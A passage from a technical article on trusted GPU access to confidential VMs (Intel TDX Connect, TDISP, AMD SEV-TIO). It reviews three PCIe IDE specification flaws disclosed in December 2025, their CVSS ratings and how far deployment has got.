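After this, the GPU can fetch weights without a staging buffer. It sends a read request with the T bit set. The root port decrypts and authenticates the request, then passes it to the IOMMU with the T bit still set. The IOMMU has two sets of tables. The host kernel manages the set for ordinary requests, and the TDX module controls the set for trusted ones. Only a trusted request can reach private memory. The CPU's memory controller decrypts the weights, and the root port encrypts them again before sending them to the GPU.

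The trusted tables point to the same protected page tables that the VM uses, so a hostile kernel can't map the same address to one block of memory for the GPU and another for the VM. The design also addresses the leftover IOMMU cache entries that Zhu, Kim and colleagues exploited in 2017. The hardware labels cached translations as trusted or untrusted, and the TDX module makes sure the host has cleared old ones before it frees a private page or detaches a device.

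The main benefit of IDE hardware is speed, because the CPU no longer has to encrypt each block in software. *CVM-STORE* (Sommer, Misono and colleagues, 2026) measured AES-GCM with 256-bit keys at 4.2 to 4.4 GB/s inside a confidential VM, close to the 4 GB/s limit on early H100 systems. IDE hardware that kept up with a PCIe 5.0 link would remove this limit and make offloading practical again.

Better software can recover some of this speed without TDISP. Sommer and colleagues built a storage system that encrypts one piece of data while another is in transit. For large objects, its write speed was within about 1% of the drive's full speed, and its read speed was within 1 to 19%. Storage is easier to protect this way than a GPU, however, because a drive can keep the data encrypted and never has to compute on it.

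Direct access also increases the damage that a faulty GPU could do. Gu and colleagues note that the VM then has to trust the device. An attacker who took control of an approved GPU, as in GPUBreach, could plausibly read the session keys and prompts in the VM's private memory. Neither IDE nor a locked configuration would prevent this, because the requests would come from the approved GPU.

AMD's equivalent is SEV-TIO. Asad and colleagues describe it as letting a device that has passed attestation access a confidential VM's private memory without a bounce buffer. It relies on the same PCIe standards, and AMD's secure processor does the job that the TDX module does on Intel's CPUs.

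### Three gaps in the specification

On 9 December 2025, the PCI Special Interest Group (PCI-SIG), which maintains the PCIe standard, disclosed three flaws in these protections. Four Intel employees, Arie Aharon, Makaram Raghunandan, Scott Constable and Shalini Sharma, found them. Each flaw may cause a port to accept a genuine packet at the wrong time or match it to the wrong request. None of them breaks AES-GCM or reveals a key.

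**Forbidden IDE Reordering (CVE-2025-9612)** is a flaw that could let an attacker rearrange encrypted packets without detection and cause a device to use outdated data. PCIe lets some packets overtake others, so a port can't reject every packet that arrives out of order. However, a read should not overtake an earlier write, or it may return the old value. AMD's *PCIe Specification Issues* (2025) attributes the flaw to insufficient guidance on packet order and unique tags. Intel's *Platform Security Guidance* calls the fix, a change to the standard, "IDE Escort". The CERT Coordination Center expected it in versions 6.5 and 7.1 of the specification, and notes that manufacturers can also apply it to PCIe 5 systems.

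**Completion Timeout Redirection (CVE-2025-9613)** involves the tags that match replies to read requests. Suppose the GPU sends a read with tag 7 and the reply takes too long. The GPU times out the request and uses tag 7 for a different read. If the first reply then arrives, the GPU may accept it as the reply to the second read. Cybersecurity Help's *Multiple vulnerabilities in PCI Express (PCIe) Base Specification documentation* (2025) explains that the standard gave too little guidance on reusing tags after a timeout. AMD warns that data could reach the wrong security context, such as another confidential VM. The fix is new implementation guidance for manufacturers.

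**Delayed Posted Redirection (CVE-2025-9614)** can occur when a device moves from one VM to another. The sender of a posted request, such as a memory write, does not wait for a reply, so it may not know that the request is still in transit. According to AMD, the standard gave too little guidance on changing keys and clearing old packets during the move. A write from the first VM's session could therefore take effect in the second VM's session. Intel describes the correction as new implementation guidance and recommends the first production release of TDX Connect as an additional defence.

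The Hacker News quotes PCI-SIG as warning that all three flaws could let an attacker "breach isolation between trusted execution environments". Intel listed some Xeon 6 processors as affected, and AMD believed that its EPYC 9005 series might be. NVIDIA told the CERT Coordination Center that it was not affected, but gave no reason. One possible reason is that GPU-CC was using software encryption and a staging buffer instead of IDE. Of the 25 organisations on the list, 19, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, had an unknown status.

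### How serious the flaws are for a confidential VM

Severity ratings for the flaws differ by source. Intel (2025) rated each flaw 3.0 out of 10 on version 3.1 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) and 1.8 on version 4.0, both of which count as low. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) rated the reordering flaw 5.1, or medium, on version 3.1 (CVE Program, *CVE-2025-9612*, 2025).

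The two ratings assume the same limited loss of confidentiality and integrity, and differ only on how hard the attack is. Intel assumed that the attack was complex and required high privileges, while CISA assumed low complexity and no privileges. Intel's assumptions seem more realistic because, according to the CERT Coordination Center, an attacker needs physical or low-level access to the PCIe interface.

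Even so, a low CVSS score is less reassuring here than for most software. CVSS lowers the score when an attack needs high privileges, because few attackers have them. In confidential computing, the host kernel is assumed to be hostile, so the privilege requirement doesn't protect a confidential VM.

It is less clear whether a compromised kernel could exploit the flaws without extra hardware. Intel's advisory describes the attacker as privileged system software, which fits a host kernel. AMD refers to "local or physical attackers on the PCIe bus", and Cybersecurity Help's *Improper validation of integrity check value in PCI Express (PCIe) Base Specification* places the reordering attacker between the two ports.

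Delayed Posted Redirection seems the easiest of these flaws for the kernel to exploit, because the kernel decides when to move a device from one VM to another. It would still need an old write to arrive late enough. To exploit Completion Timeout Redirection, it would have to delay a reply past the timeout, perhaps by congesting or reconfiguring a switch. Reordering seems hardest to cause from software, since a normal switch should not let a read overtake a write. An interposer or a compromised switch would give the attacker much more control. These are inferences from the published descriptions, not experimental results. CISA recorded no known exploitation two days after the disclosure.

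### What is in use

As of October 2026, trusted device assignment is still at an early stage. In a post about its data-centre products, Intel wrote that Xeon 6 processors supported TDX Connect but that the host software would probably arrive later in 2025. It also said that NVIDIA planned to support direct device access on Blackwell.

The software has taken longer. According to Intel's December 2025 security advisory, the first production release of TDX Connect was still to come, expected with version 2.1 of the TDX module. This limited the immediate effect of the three flaws on Intel's customers. In February 2026, Intel's specification for communication between the VM and the host, which TDX Connect also needs, was still labelled a draft (Intel, 2026).

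Linux 6.19, released the same month, added what Gu and colleagues call initial support for PCIe link encryption and device authentication, the first stages of the process. A working system also needs support in the host, the VM and the device's driver for locking the device, approving it and giving it access to private memory.

NVIDIA's driver 590 still relied on the staging buffer, and Sommer and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that TDISP was "not yet widely commercially available". This is a reason to be cautious about product descriptions, although a newer driver or a limited cloud service may have direct access. A CPU, GPU and operating system can each support part of the design without giving the customer a complete encrypted path into private memory. Customers who need that path should ask the provider whether the GPU is running under TDISP, and check the device's state from inside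 the VM.
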